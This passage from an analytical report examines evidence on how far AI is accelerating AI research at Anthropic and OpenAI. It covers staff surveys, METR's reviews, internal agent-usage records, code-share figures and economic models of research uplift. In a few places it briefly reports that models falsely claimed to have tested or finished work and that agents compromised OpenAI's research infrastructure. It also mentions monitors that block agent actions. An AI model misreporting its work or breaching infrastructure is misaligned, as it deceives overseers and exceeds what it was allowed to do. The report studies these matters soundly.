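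METR also thought that the wording might have encouraged low estimates. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input on ruling ASL-4 out or in. ASL-4 is the level of safeguards that Anthropic associated with the threshold. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee could easily infer which answer the company expected and how a different answer might hurt the company.

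METR rated the framing, the selective follow-up and the small sample as minor issues. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up seems more than a minor issue, because it changed the reported number of positive answers from five to none. With a sample this small, even if Anthropic had picked the 16 employees at random from its technical staff, 0 positive answers would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about one in six of the whole staff giving a positive answer.

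Even a better survey would have left another gap in the argument. METR points out that AI could dramatically accelerate progress without fully automating research, for instance by doing all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. This gap mattered more by the time of METR's review, because only the acceleration threshold remained in Anthropic's policy.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's published evidence. The months of public use are strong evidence, but they could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

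METR recommended offering an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. This change would take no extra work and help a great deal, because sixteen answers of "below 1%" would have meant an average below 1%. METR also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. It suggested that Anthropic track other signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research.

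METR expected Anthropic to correct its report by disclosing that a respondent had never directly answered and by restoring the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to the scaffold, and omitting the word made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR wrote an updated version of its review that drops these two objections and keeps the rest. Rewording the report could not fix the answer options, because the survey was already over.

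### Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its staff's initial answers. One of 18 participants thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance that it would be one after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that talking to the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but did not do so this time. METR had sent Anthropic a list of its objections in late March, although Anthropic does not link the change to them.

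By this measure, Mythos Preview was no closer to the threshold than Opus 4.6. Five of 18 respondents (28%) gave a positive answer, compared with five of 16 (31%) initially for Opus 4.6. Yet Mythos Preview was clearly more capable, and Anthropic was less confident that it was below the threshold for automated AI research than it had been about any previous model. With groups this small, chance could easily hide a real increase. People may also raise their standard for a replacement as they get used to better models and notice more of what a junior colleague does.

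Anthropic considered the survey consistent with its finding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but gave more weight to its experience of using the model every day. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, talked to employees, watched how research was going and judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. An advantage over a survey is that the officer can ask for details and look at the work. But the conclusion then depends even more on one person, and Anthropic conceded that the basis for the judgement was hard to explain to others.

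Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Mythos 5 in June. To support its judgement, it searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. It published five of these mistakes, including one in which the model reported that it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. Outsiders can assess such examples for themselves, which they cannot do with a survey answer of "unlikely".

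### How much more staff think they get done

Self-reported productivity gains depend heavily on who answers. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, and interviewed 53 of them. The study was about how their jobs were changing and was not part of a threshold determination. On average, employees estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

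Only 14% of these employees reported gains of more than 100%. Three months later, half of the group that assessed Opus 4.5 reported gains of at least 100%. Opus 4.5 was better than the models available in August, but Anthropic had picked most of the second group from its heaviest users, and the August study had found a strong correlation between use and reported productivity. The two surveys therefore don't show how much of the increase came from the model.

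A single person can also move the average in a small survey. Estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If all 16 participants gave an estimate and one of them said 700%, the other 15 averaged

(16 × 152% − 700%) / 15 ≈ 115%

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of about 4-fold, compared with using no AI. A later METR survey describes the source as a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. A geometric mean is less sensitive to a few extreme answers, and 130 people are a much better sample than 16. But the 4-fold figure is not directly comparable with the 2-fold median for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic used a different average and a different group of people.

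The August study is more informative about automation than about speed. More than half of the employees said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Some took this to mean work that needed no checking, and others work that needed only light oversight. Either way, most were still closely involved in most of their work, although many used Claude constantly. A model could therefore make employees much more productive while being nowhere near able to do their jobs.

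### Speed and value

Some of the time people report saving is on work they would otherwise have skipped. In the August study, employees estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this amounts to about 16% of everything they did. This extra work included dashboards and small repairs to badly organised code.

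Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students, founders and managers. METR tried to separate gains in speed (how much faster people do their tasks with AI) from gains in value (how much more their work is worth to them, their team or their managers).

METR gives an example in which the two differ sharply. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week building a small website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long without it, and does the rest of the week's work as before. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken

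0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks

That is a 3.9-fold gain in speed, but the academic has produced one website and slightly less of everything else. If the website is worth about as much as the work it displaced, the gain in value is close to zero.

To measure value, METR asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. The median gain in value was 1.4-fold to 2-fold, depending on the question, while the median gain in speed was 3-fold. On one value question, people estimated a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025 and a 2-fold gain for March 2026, and forecast a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027.

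METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed rather than value when they reported a 4-fold gain with Mythos Preview. If the ratio between speed and value in METR's survey also held at Anthropic, the gain in value would be about 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's staff do different work from METR's respondents. Still, a company could greatly overestimate its gain in research output by assuming that it equals the gain in speed.

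The thresholds are more closely related to the value of work than to its speed, but value is harder to estimate. Someone who thinks that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also think that they would have produced half as much value without it, but answers to these two questions differed more than METR had expected. Seven people reported at least a 10-fold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

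METR's respondents may not be typical either, since only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group it examined. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about its earlier research on people overestimating how much AI helps them, and corrected for it. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

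### Whether to believe the staff

The best argument for surveys is that employees know what their work requires. No test suite covers everything a junior researcher learns in a few months, such as which experiments a team cares about or why it abandoned an earlier approach.

Staff at Anthropic did notice weaknesses that the tests had missed. They reported that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity, did not understand the organisation's priorities when making tradeoffs and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. Some had seen it finish a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day, but with a person helping it. These comments are better evidence against full automation than the 0 out of 16, because an employee does not need to be good at estimating probabilities to describe an essential part of the job that the model repeatedly fails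 at.

Numerical estimates of productivity are less trustworthy. On average, the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported 2-fold gain would be about 1.3-fold. The factor may differ for other people with better tools, but an error of this size would be enough to change a conclusion about whether productivity had reached a threshold.

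METR associated slowdowns with conditions such as large projects that the developer knows well, and these closely match the work that Anthropic's employees said they kept for themselves. The employees may have learned to use AI where it helps and avoid it elsewhere, while METR's trial assigned tasks at random. This is a good reason to think that the employees gain more from AI than METR's developers did, but it does not show that they can tell how much.

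People may be better at comparing models with each other than with working without AI, which few of them still do. None of the 16 participants in the Opus 4.6 survey thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. They had used these models recently for similar work, so the comparison required less imagination. Their answers also provide some evidence about the pace of progress, though only for one interval and without a common scale.

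Conflicts of interest could distort the answers in both directions. Employees have reason to be enthusiastic about their company's product and could overestimate how much it helps. They also know that a positive answer to the replacement question could bring new obligations or delay a release, and few people like to conclude that a machine can do their job. These pressures would produce high productivity estimates and few positive answers about replacement, as in all of Anthropic's surveys. But honest respondents would answer the same way if the model helped a great deal and still could not work alone.

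Staff judgements are also less reliable when people have had little time with a new model. METR was especially sceptical that people who had hardly used a model could judge how good it might become with better tools. Early impressions can be too favourable. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that it had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than they had first appeared, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Early impressions can also be too unfavourable, because people have not yet found the best ways to use a model. An experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's kernel speedup, and most of the 16 respondents had presumably never used that scaffold.

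A company could reduce several of these errors without waiting for a full trial. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the value of an employee's work more objectively than the employee does. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, so that it can compare their forecasts with what they report later. It also proposes asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. In METR's survey, where nobody risked losing anything, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month.

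## Records of the work AI agents do inside laboratories

AI companies can also keep records of the tasks researchers give to agents, including the request, what the agent did and how long it ran. These records don't depend on anyone's memory. They cover real work, including the messy parts that test suites leave out, and the company can analyse them every month without asking anyone to stop using AI. If agents did a junior researcher's whole job for months without help, the records would show it, so they are one of the few kinds of evidence that could in principle establish that a capability threshold has been reached. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 fall well short of that, and some measure activity more than research.

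### Running time, spending and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI published figures from its own records in September and November 2026. The table combines the August figures from the September report with the October figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

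| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

Until June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By October, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

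Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that an agent-workday is not equivalent to a day of a person's work. An agent that goes in circles for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that solves a hard problem, and an agent that gets faster at the same job adds less. Counting agent-workdays can also understate the work done, since the agents in METR's RE-Bench study could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the August figure, which OpenAI had called effort, as more than three days of research output for every day that people work.

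Spending is no better a measure of output. The median researcher's use quadrupled in about two months, while average running time less than doubled. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the latest increase could reflect more activity, a shift to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and their scaffolds behave. A researcher who sends the same requests to a more expensive model spends more without getting more research done.

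Experiment counts are closer to what the thresholds are about. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the period. If a company doubles its supply of chips and keeps its experiments the same size, its researchers can run twice as many without any help from AI. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to publish the number of experiments per unit of computing power and their typical size.

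OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments in August even though the company was holding back work on its strongest model, Astra. In July, OpenAI had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. From 7 August, it restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

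Some of the most convincing evidence in the September report is about how often researchers asked other people for help. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments noticed that fewer came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts increased to match. Researchers who stopped asking colleagues presumably found good enough help elsewhere, which suggests that agents have eased a real but fairly minor bottleneck. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote.

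### How OpenAI judges whether an agent succeeded

The success rate on delegated tasks is more informative than any of these totals. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

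There are too many sessions for people to read, so OpenAI uses an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to investigate each case and judge the outcome. In its September report, OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. For example, if the task was to repair a crashed training job, the outcome might be clear from whether the job then ran. OpenAI also left out any point on its graphs based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated its method for the November comparison, so the rates in the two reports do not form one series.

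Excluding uncertain cases can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks as uncertain and 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks, as successes. The true rate would be 32% if all the uncertain tasks were failures and 62% if they were all successes. Failures may well be more common among the uncertain tasks, because a researcher who gives up on an agent and does the job by hand leaves no clear ending in the record.

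The classifier can also misjudge the cases it assesses. Agents sometimes report that they have finished when they have not, as Anthropic found with its own models. If newer models make these false reports more persuasive, a classifier that relies partly on the reports will record an improvement that didn't happen. OpenAI could check for this by having researchers judge a random sample of their own sessions and publishing how often their judgments differ from the classifier's.

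Staff also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that their choices may have changed. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and agents' success rates stay at 79% on the first and 25% on the second. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. This is a realistic worry, because monitoring runs was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. But researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes in what researchers delegate. A better test would be to give October's agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

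OpenAI's rates look low compared with METR's time horizons. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 11 hours, yet months later OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Real tasks are messier than METR's, which probably explains some of the gap. The rest may arise because the two sets of time estimates are for people who know the work to different degrees. On the few problems where METR compared them, people who maintained the software were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors new to it. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might therefore take a contractor between 15 and 54 hours.

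OpenAI's published rates also lack a human baseline. Junior researchers ask for help too, and some of their projects fail. A 46% success rate is still good evidence against full automation, because a researcher who couldn't finish most half-day tasks alone would need a great deal of supervision. A rate of 80% would be harder to interpret, because it might be better or worse than a typical new employee's.

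### The "automated research intern"

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It announced in its September report that it had reached the goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The published evidence supports only part of this. The longest tasks with results discussed in the September report would take a person four to eight hours, and humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successes on those tasks. Even in October, agents finished only 35% of tasks of that length unaided. Neither figure contradicts the claim, because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. An agent that completed one in ten three-day tasks would arguably qualify. METR has found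 that agents can complete some software projects that would take experts weeks, so the claim, which is easy to satisfy as worded, is probably true.

Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. This would matter less if OpenAI had stated a success rate in advance. Anthropic did so for its survey on Opus 4.5, and although its rule was lenient, outsiders could see whether the company followed it.

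The intern is much less capable than the entry-level researcher in Anthropic's 2025 policy, whose job includes working out what needs doing, keeping up with colleagues' changing plans and staying useful for months. A person defines each of the intern's tasks and directs the work, so a company could run thousands of interns and still need junior researchers. The intern goal is also separate from the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's safety policy. An intern is a weaker assistant than the mid-career engineer that High refers to, though a researcher can have many interns at once.

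OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Such a system would be much closer to the thresholds for automation. The current records contain little evidence about it because people still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

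### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes. Headlines about its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* give different shares: The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder's was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The share presumably depends on which code one counts. According to Infobae's report on an Anthropic securities filing from October, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level.

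These two figures are consistent only if Claude's share is well above 90% or the filing counts code in two different ways. If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024, their code would be 1/45 of the total, and Claude would have written about 98%. If Claude's share were exactly 90%, engineers would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as they did in 2024, which is hard to believe.

Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers would get less than twice as much done if AI wrote 90% of the code, rather than the ten times that the share alone might suggest. The reason given is that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. Engineers also do things other than write code, so any inference from code to research speed, such as Kwa's, depends on how much extra code can make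 up for a shortage of everything else.

The quality of the code also matters. Anthropic judged that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its staff's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, according to The Decoder. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but presumably nobody would have spent four years on them. Counting code contributions would also give the same result for 800 trivial edits as for 800 of these fixes.

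The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. One remedy is to have Claude review code too. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, it found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release.

### How Anthropic rated the work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, goes beyond code and estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology news site, describes the method:

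1. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI was involved.
4. A separate Claude evaluator rated the degree of automation on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

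The index then weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task if it reaches AL4, meaning it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In Anthropic's example, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs and tests it, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The lack of fully autonomous work is good evidence that Claude could not yet replace all of Anthropic's research staff, which is one of the two ways to meet the company's 2026 threshold.

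The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. A kind of task counts as led only once it passes AL4, so if Claude was just below that level on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it at about the same time. By August, around two thirds of the work was at the collaboration level, just below AL4. The index could therefore rise steeply again, but it could also stall if the remaining tasks need a kind of judgement that Claude lacks.

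A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog raises a more basic objection to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, which is that AI changes what work a company does. Suppose researchers do their usual 100 hours of work, and Claude leads another 35 hours of work on small tools and extra analyses that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 35 of 135 hours, or 26%, without having taken over any of the original work. Measuring Claude's share of a fixed list of tasks from before agents were common would show how much it had taken over.

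Anthropic's figure is also not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic estimates a share of all its research work, while OpenAI estimates a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that half unaided, agents would be doing 23% of the total alone.

Another problem is that Claude did much of the analysis. A separate evaluator helps catch careless mistakes, but two copies of Claude may share the same idea of what counts as leading a task. An outsider with access to the underlying records could check a sample, and Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. The public may still not see the evidence. METR saw confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was free to publish its main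 conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What else companies could publish

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, each with an automation rating from 0 to 5. OpenAI uses the categories to sort what its agents write, and Anthropic uses the scale to rate its own tasks. If both companies published automation ratings for the paper's tasks, outsiders could compare them directly.

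In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of 14 metrics to track how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. The table lists the 11 that they recommend to particular companies, governments or outside groups, and what OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published on each by November 2026.

| Metric | Published by late 2026 |
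| --- | --- |
| Tests of AI research ability | Yes, by both |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Not for their own researchers' ordinary work |
| Staff surveys | Yes, by both |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | No figures, though OpenAI says that people still make such decisions |
| How researchers spend their time | Partly, by OpenAI, which estimates effort by research area |
| Reviews of how well oversight worked | Partly, such as Anthropic's study of bugs that an AI reviewer would have caught |
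| Incidents of AI subverting controls | Individual incidents, but no comparable rates |
| Number of researchers | No regular figures |
| How computing power is divided | Yes, by Anthropic, for one week in July |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital | Partly, by OpenAI, which publishes agent use at list prices |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | No |

The capital share, meaning the share of spending that goes mostly to computing power rather than salaries, would be especially useful. If AI is replacing researchers, a growing share of the budget should go to running AI systems. OpenAI's median of $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is substantial even next to a researcher's pay. But that figure is based on list prices rather than what it costs OpenAI to run its own models, and it leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

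Chan and colleagues argue that the metrics are most useful together, because each has weaknesses that others can offset. For instance, they would be concerned if a company used AI for a growing number of high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in AI-generated research. At present, the companies publish much more about how much work their agents do than about how often the agents' mistakes get past review. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on oversight. IT之家 reports that a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent actions in August, which is over 20,000 actions. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review around 50.

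Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect it confidentially and publish industry-wide totals. Even complete records might not settle how close the companies are to runaway acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the existing evidence insufficient and favours better access to indicators. But it warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Two experts could see the same 46% success rate and disagree about whether the remaining 54% hardly matters or holds everything else back.

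## How time saved on tasks turns into faster AI progress

Whether it matters that agents cannot do some of the work depends on how much that work holds up everything else. The simplest way to calculate this is to treat research as a fixed list of tasks. Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times as fast and does not help with the rest. Then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If AI does 60% of a 100-hour project ten times as fast, that part takes 6 hours instead of 60. The other 40 hours remain, so the project takes 46 hours, a 2.2-fold speed-up. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 40 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5-fold. The remaining 40% is a bottleneck, a part of research that limits the speed of the whole because AI does not speed it up. Computer scientists call this principle Amdahl's law.

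| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up needed on that share to double the whole | Greatest possible speed-up of the whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Unlimited | 2-fold |
| 60% | 6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 80% | 2.7-fold | 5-fold |
| 95% | 2.1-fold | 20-fold |

Doing half of the work instantly speeds up research about as much as doing 95% of it twice as fast. In Anthropic's index, Claude leads about 26% of the work and shares roughly another 65% with people. Suppose these shares reflect how long the work would take without AI. If Claude did its 26% instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If it also doubled the speed of the shared work, research would be 2.4 times as fast. In this example, doubling the speed of the shared work saves more time than doing Claude's 26% instantly, but Anthropic's index does not measure how much faster Claude makes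 the shared work.

The formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. CSET describes an alternative, the "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot do. Researchers can also do more of the tasks that AI has sped up, which would make the overall speed-up larger than the formula predicts.

### Adding computing power

AI that writes code faster does not give a company more chips for its experiments. Economists describe such situations with a production function, which calculates output from the amounts of each input. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests this one for improvements in algorithms:

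algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour, computing power and algorithmic progress are all expressed as multiples of their starting values. Labour here means the same people working faster, which is worth more than hiring extra people. If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. To double progress with the same computing power, labour must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

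Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. For overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithmic progress must therefore be 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which requires 5.3 times as much labour. Under Anthropic's illustrative figures, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast, which requires 7.4 times as much labour.

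Greenblatt considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress takes a 3.7-fold increase in labour at 0.7 and a 21-fold increase at 0.3.

In this formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A more general version allows for the possibility that it cannot:

algorithmic progress = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

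The result depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. They do so easily when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, extra labour soon becomes nearly useless without more computing power. At σ = 0, extra labour alone has no effect. Greenblatt's formula is the case where σ = 1. If σ = 0.5 and computing power stays constant, the general version becomes the bottleneck formula, with s = 0.55 and k equal to the increase in labour.

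| σ | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to double overall progress | Greatest possible speed-up of algorithmic progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 3.0-fold | 4.1-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 3.5-fold | 5.3-fold | No limit |
| 0.7 | 4.3-fold | 8.0-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 11-fold | Impossible | 2.2-fold |
| 0.3 | Impossible | Impossible | 1.4-fold |

If labour and computing power can easily replace each other, the exact value of σ, which measures how easily they do so, makes little difference. When σ is below about 0.7, small changes in it can determine whether AI that only speeds up researchers could ever meet Anthropic's acceleration threshold.

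Researchers know very little about the true value of σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This implies that the two substitute easily, with σ at 2.58. But the training runs for the best models also became much larger, so an experiment at nearly that scale became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

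The two estimates imply opposite answers, though both come from the same 27 observations. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company's research always used a third as much computing power as its training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the results, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed much over the decade.

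### How much uplift a doubling would take

In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the 4-fold gain its staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview translated into less than a doubling of overall progress, because testing promising ideas at scale takes computing power. It thought the gain would have to be about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold, to double progress.

Anthropic did not publish the calculation. With Greenblatt's other assumptions, a 40-fold requirement corresponds to σ of about 0.55, which implies a fairly severe shortage of chips. Greenblatt is very sceptical of the 40-fold figure, and says the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give a requirement of about 8-fold. Anthropic may have meant only that staff would have to report a 40-fold gain in its survey, and those answers may have little to do with research output.

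The disagreement matters because, by Greenblatt's formula, a true 4-fold uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the threshold. Greenblatt guessed at the time that the true uplift was about 1.55-fold, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic held in August that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

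### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to estimate uplift without relying on self-reported productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that they used to spend half of their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. A formula like Greenblatt's then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8-fold.

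This estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, people would spend less of their time coding as coding got faster, so they would have to code extremely fast to produce eight times as much. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they would code 23 times as fast and spend only 17% of their time on it, which gives an uplift of 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, with an elasticity of 3, they would code only 4.2 times as fast but spend 95% of their time on it, which gives an uplift of 3.07-fold.

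The narrow range is partly a coincidence, because the elasticity barely affects the estimated uplift when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4. In Kwa's model, a 45-fold rise, roughly what Anthropic reported for the third quarter, would mean an uplift of 3.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7-fold with 1 and 12-fold with 2. The method would therefore give a much less precise estimate for the third quarter than it did for the spring.

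The main objections concern the code itself. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa's central guess, based on METR's 2025 trial, is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which would mean real output rose only 4.4-fold. With that output figure, a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an uplift between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold. People may also write code that is barely worth having, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Much of the new code may be for products such as Claude Code, which attract customers but don't necessarily speed up research.

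Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, commented on a draft that a 2-fold uplift was plausible but that Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that only about half of it might have much value. Real output would then have risen about 2.7-fold, and the uplift would be 1.6-fold. Kwa's overall estimate of about 2.5-fold allows for some of these problems, but not for all of them at the sizes Rush suggested. Both uplift estimates are well below the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

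Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa expects an uplift of about 3.5-fold to double the pace of research progress. This figure covers only algorithmic progress, whereas Anthropic's threshold covers AI progress as a whole. Greenblatt also counts bigger training runs, and on that basis an uplift of 2.8-fold would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

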